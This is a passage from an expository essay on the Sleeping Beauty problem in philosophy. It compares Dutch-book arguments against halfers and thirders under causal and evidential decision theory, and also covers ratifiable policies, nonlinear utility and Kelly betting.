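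| Bet at each awakening | +10 | −10 | −20 | +5 |
| Total over all awakenings | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

In Hitchcock's book, the bet at each awakening costs 10 and pays 20 after heads. A CDT halfer finds it fair, so a tiny bonus makes her want it. Frank Arntzenius had already pointed out in 2002 that an EDT halfer turns it down. She expects to lose 20 after tails, so she values the bet at ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5. In Briggs's book, the bet at each awakening costs 20 and pays 25 after tails, which matches the EDT thirder's price of 4/5. She values it at ⅓ × (−20) + ⅔ × 10 = 0, so a tiny bonus makes her want it too.

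The timing of the bookie's offers affects what the bets show. Joseph Halpern proposed a set of bets that would guarantee thirders a loss. Beauty bets 15 on heads at even odds on Sunday, and on Monday she takes a bet that loses 20 after heads and gains 10 after tails. She ends up 5 poorer either way. Hitchcock objected that if she knows the bookie comes only on Mondays, his arrival tells her what day it is, so her credence in heads returns to one half and she refuses the second bet. If he also comes on Tuesday, she gains 10 twice after tails and finishes 5 ahead. In Hitchcock's own set of bets, the bookie can sleep, wake and forget along with Beauty, so his offers give her no information. Briggs thinks what matters is whether Beauty gets the bets she expected, not what the bookie knows.

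Some halfers can be led into a sure loss whichever decision theory they follow. On Lewis's view, Beauty should raise her credence in heads to 2/3 if someone tells her it is Monday. Kai Draper and Joel Pust showed in 2008 that a bookie can exploit this. For example, he could sell her a $100 bet on tails for $50 on Sunday and a $100 bet on heads for $66 once she knows it is Monday. She pays $116 and gets back $100 however the coin lands. There is only one Monday, so EDT doesn't alter her price. Double-halfers, who keep a credence of one half after learning the day, avoid this loss.

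Briggs also proves that CDT thirders and EDT halfers are safe from Dutch books if Beauty is certain that she bets the same way at awakenings she can't tell apart, and if accepting a bet is no evidence about the coin and has no effects besides the bet's payoff. Under these assumptions, both weight each result of the coin by its probability times the number of awakenings it leads to. Briggs concludes that followers of CDT should be thirders and followers of EDT should be halfers.

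### White rooms and black rooms

Briggs's proof applies when Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, drops this condition. In his example, Beauty always wakes on both days, and only the colour of her room varies. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

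On Sunday, she can pay 20 for a bet that pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that pays 33 if Tuesday's room isn't grey.

| | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is not grey |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +22 | −20 |
| Bets in white or black rooms | −24 | +9 and +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. The two days' rooms are equally likely to be white then grey, white then black, or black then white. Halfers and thirders can agree on this because she wakes twice in every case. A follower of CDT therefore values the bet at ⅔ × 33 = 22 and won't pay 24 for it. But a follower of EDT notices that she would face the same choice in a black room, so accepting here suggests that she accepts there too. She values accepting at ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4, so she accepts. By the same reasoning she accepts in black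 rooms, and she loses 2 whatever happens.

According to Conitzer, her mistake is a kind of selection bias. A bet in the black room loses only if the rooms are black then grey. She has ruled that out by seeing a white room, so every black-room bet she includes in her calculation wins.

The book works only if a choice in one room is evidence about a choice in a different but symmetrical room. Beauty could avoid the loss by denying this, but Conitzer finds the denial hard to believe. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. Followers of EDT can't easily disagree, since they use the same sort of inference to avoid Hitchcock's book. The argument doesn't depend on memory loss, because it also works for two psychological twins who wake in separate rooms and share a bank account.

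### Two defences of halfers

One defence accepts that a halfer who follows CDT will lose money and denies that this makes her irrational. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, the bet at each awakening costs $40 and pays $100 after heads. Always accepting loses Beauty $10 on average. With a credence of one half, she values her options as follows:

| | Accepts on the other day | Refuses on the other day |
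|---|---|---|
| Accepts now | −$10 | +$10 |
| Refuses now | −$20 | $0 |

Accepting now is better by $10 in both columns, so she is in the position of a player in the prisoner's dilemma whose accomplice is a clone, which is a form of Newcomb's problem. On this view, she would like to refuse on both days, but she controls only what she does now. Adding a bet on Sunday that costs $65 and pays $140 after tails turns the expected loss into a sure loss of $5.

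The defence works only if her credence should be one half. For a thirder, accepting now is worth ⅓ × $60 − ⅔ × $40, a loss of $6.67, whatever she does on the other day, so the dilemma disappears. It is also odd that a halfer values accepting now at $10 more than refusing when, for all she knows, it is Tuesday. A plan to accept only on Monday would gain $10 on average, but a plan to accept only on Tuesday would lose $20.

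In *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, Zhang (2026) defends halfers in another way, by rejecting CDT for this problem. Zhang thinks that thirders confuse the weight of an event with its probability. If a game pays 1 after heads and 2 after tails, a third of the winnings come from heads in the long run, but that doesn't make the probability of heads one third. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers Beauty's credence from the break-even price, since an EDT halfer pays that price too.

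The objections to CDT are less convincing. Zhang says that CDT normally applies when the relevant facts are in the past, like the contents of Newcomb's boxes, whereas on Monday Beauty's Tuesday choice is still in the future. But CDT holds fixed whatever an act can't influence, and Beauty's Monday choice doesn't influence her Tuesday choice because she forgets it in between.

Zhang also argues that Beauty can avoid Hitchcock's sure loss by leaving the experiment. If she is sure to accept the bet on the other day, she values both accepting and refusing now at about −5, so a rational person would want neither. Leaving may be good advice, but part of the complaint is that she needs to leave to avoid the loss. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer likewise paid to avoid a choice she knew she would make badly.

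The last objection concerns a version with 100 awakenings after tails. Beauty is then more likely to vary her choices, which should make CDT more suitable, yet a CDT halfer loses more the more often she accepts the bet. This is true, but a CDT thirder would have a credence of only 1/101 in heads and would refuse the bet every time. The example counts against combining CDT with a credence of one half, as Hitchcock's Dutch book already did.

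Zhang concludes that EDT suits the problem better and that one half is the right credence in heads. But Zhang doesn't answer Conitzer's Dutch book against followers of EDT. Zhang also holds that Beauty's credence in heads should rise to 2/3 when she learns it is Monday, which makes her vulnerable to Draper and Pust's Dutch book.

### When the choices have to match

In the bets so far, the gain from accepting at one awakening hasn't depended on what Beauty does at the other. Conitzer calls such games additive and proves that a CDT thirder always maximises her average winnings in them, as calculated before the experiment. A CDT halfer sometimes fails to maximise hers.

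Now suppose that accepting costs 1 at each awakening, and Beauty receives 8 only if the coin lands tails and she accepts both times. Her best choice at one awakening depends on what she expects to do at the other, so self-ratification matters again. A policy is ratifiable if no other choice would be better at the present awakening, supposing she follows the policy whenever she wakes.

For a CDT thirder, always accepting and always refusing are both ratifiable. If she always accepts, accepting now is worth ⅔ × 8 − 1, or about 4.3, more than refusing. If she always refuses, she would lose 1 by accepting now and win nothing. Yet beforehand, always accepting is worth ½ × (8 − 2) − ½ × 1 = 2.5, while always refusing is worth 0.

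Whether she ends up accepting or refusing can depend on where her deliberation starts. Let *a* be her credence that, if the coin landed tails, she accepts at the other awakening. Accepting now is worth 16*a*/3 − 1 more than refusing, which is positive only if *a* is above 3/16. If *a* starts below 3/16, deliberation leads her to refuse. This problem does not arise here under EDT, because accepting is worth 2.5 for a halfer and about 3.7 for a thirder.

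The thirder's calculation does have an advantage over the halfer's. Suppose Beauty can leave each choice to chance, accepting with probability *a* every time she wakes. The value of this policy beforehand is 4*a*² − 1.5*a*, and its slope is

8*a* − 1.5 = 1.5 × (16*a*/3 − 1)

The expression in brackets is the CDT thirder's value for accepting now, and 1.5 is the average number of awakenings. She therefore wants to accept exactly when a higher *a* would improve the policy, so she never has a reason to deviate from the best policy. She can also lack a reason to deviate from other policies, even the worst one, *a* = 3/16, which has a value of about −0.14 and leaves her indifferent between accepting and refusing. A CDT halfer's value for accepting is 4*a* − 1, which changes sign at *a* = 1/4, where the policy's value has neither a maximum nor a minimum.

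If Beauty can't randomise, the best policy may not be ratifiable. James Shaw used a game of this kind in 2013 to argue against thirders. Beauty wakes once after heads and four times after tails, and presses Left or Right each time. Always pressing Left earns her $250 on average, and always pressing Right earns $200. But a CDT thirder who is sure that she presses the same button at any other awakenings expects $20 more from pressing Right now, whether that button is Left or Right.

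Conitzer doubts that her credence is the cause, because the same thing happens in a game without a coin. In Three Awakenings, Beauty wakes three times. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice, and $100 if all three times. If she presses Left on both other days, pressing Right now raises her total from $200 to $300. If she presses Right on both other days, it raises her total from nothing to $100. So under CDT she always presses Right and receives $100, though she would have received $200 by always pressing Left. If she could randomise, she would do best to press Right about 15% of the time, for an average of about $221.

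A bookie who took $200 off each of these payoffs would be certain to make $100 from her, although she could have broken even by always pressing Left. Halfers and thirders agree on the credences here, so only her decision rule can be at fault.

Korzukhin (2020), in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, presents a Dutch book against CDT thirders in a generalised version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. Conitzer's theorem implies that a CDT thirder is safe from Dutch books if she knows the bets in advance, if accepting one affects neither her later awakenings nor the other bets, and if awakenings she can't tell apart always bring the same offer. Korzukhin's scenario must therefore break at least one of these conditions. Korzukhin argues that CDT lets the values of outcomes Beauty knows to be impossible influence her choice. In Three Awakenings, the $300 for pressing Right exactly once is such an outcome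 if she is certain that she chooses alike every time.

Korzukhin uses this Dutch book and Briggs's to argue for halfing, since between them they work against thirders under both decision theories, and uses this one and Hitchcock's to argue against CDT. But Hitchcock's and Conitzer's books between them also work against halfers under both theories. If any Dutch book in any variant of the problem is enough to rule out a position, all four combinations of credence and decision theory are ruled out.

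### Winnings that add up unequally

Even when the dollar payoffs of two bets simply add, the utility of taking one can depend on whether Beauty takes the other. Suppose she is a CDT thirder with $100, her utility is the logarithm of her final wealth, and at each awakening she can buy a bet that pays $100 on tails. If she refuses on the other day, she will pay up to $53.44 now. If she accepts on the other day, she will pay only up to $45.39, because a win now would come on top of another win and matter less to her.

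At any price between these two, always accepting and always refusing are both self-frustrating. At $50, for example, the two policies are equally good beforehand, and she would do slightly better by accepting at random half the time. If her utility is her wealth squared, a second win is worth more to her than the first. Her limit is then $78.47 if she refuses on the other day and $81.19 if she accepts. Both policies are ratifiable between these prices.

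Small stakes help here, as they did with ordinary bets. With logarithmic utility and a stake of $1, both limits are within a fifth of a cent of the linear price of 66.7 cents. Small stakes don't help in the game that pays 8 for two acceptances, because the prize depends on both choices.

*Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) drops the assumption that Beauty should maximise her expected winnings and has her maximise the growth rate of her wealth instead. She follows the Kelly criterion, which tells a gambler what fraction of her wealth to stake on each bet. This avoids the dependence between bets. Two wins in a row multiply her wealth twice, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so each bet adds the same amount whatever happens to the other. If she stakes a fraction *f* of her wealth on tails at even odds, a CDT thirder's value on waking is

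⅓ log(1 − *f*) + ⅔ log(1 + *f*)

Before the experiment, the value of the same policy is ½ log(1 − *f*) + ½ × 2 log(1 + *f*), which is one and a half times as large. Both are highest when she stakes a third of her wealth. A CDT halfer would stake nothing, but an EDT halfer would also stake a third, because her formula on waking is the same as on Sunday. The calculation therefore supports a credence of one third only for someone who already accepts CDT.
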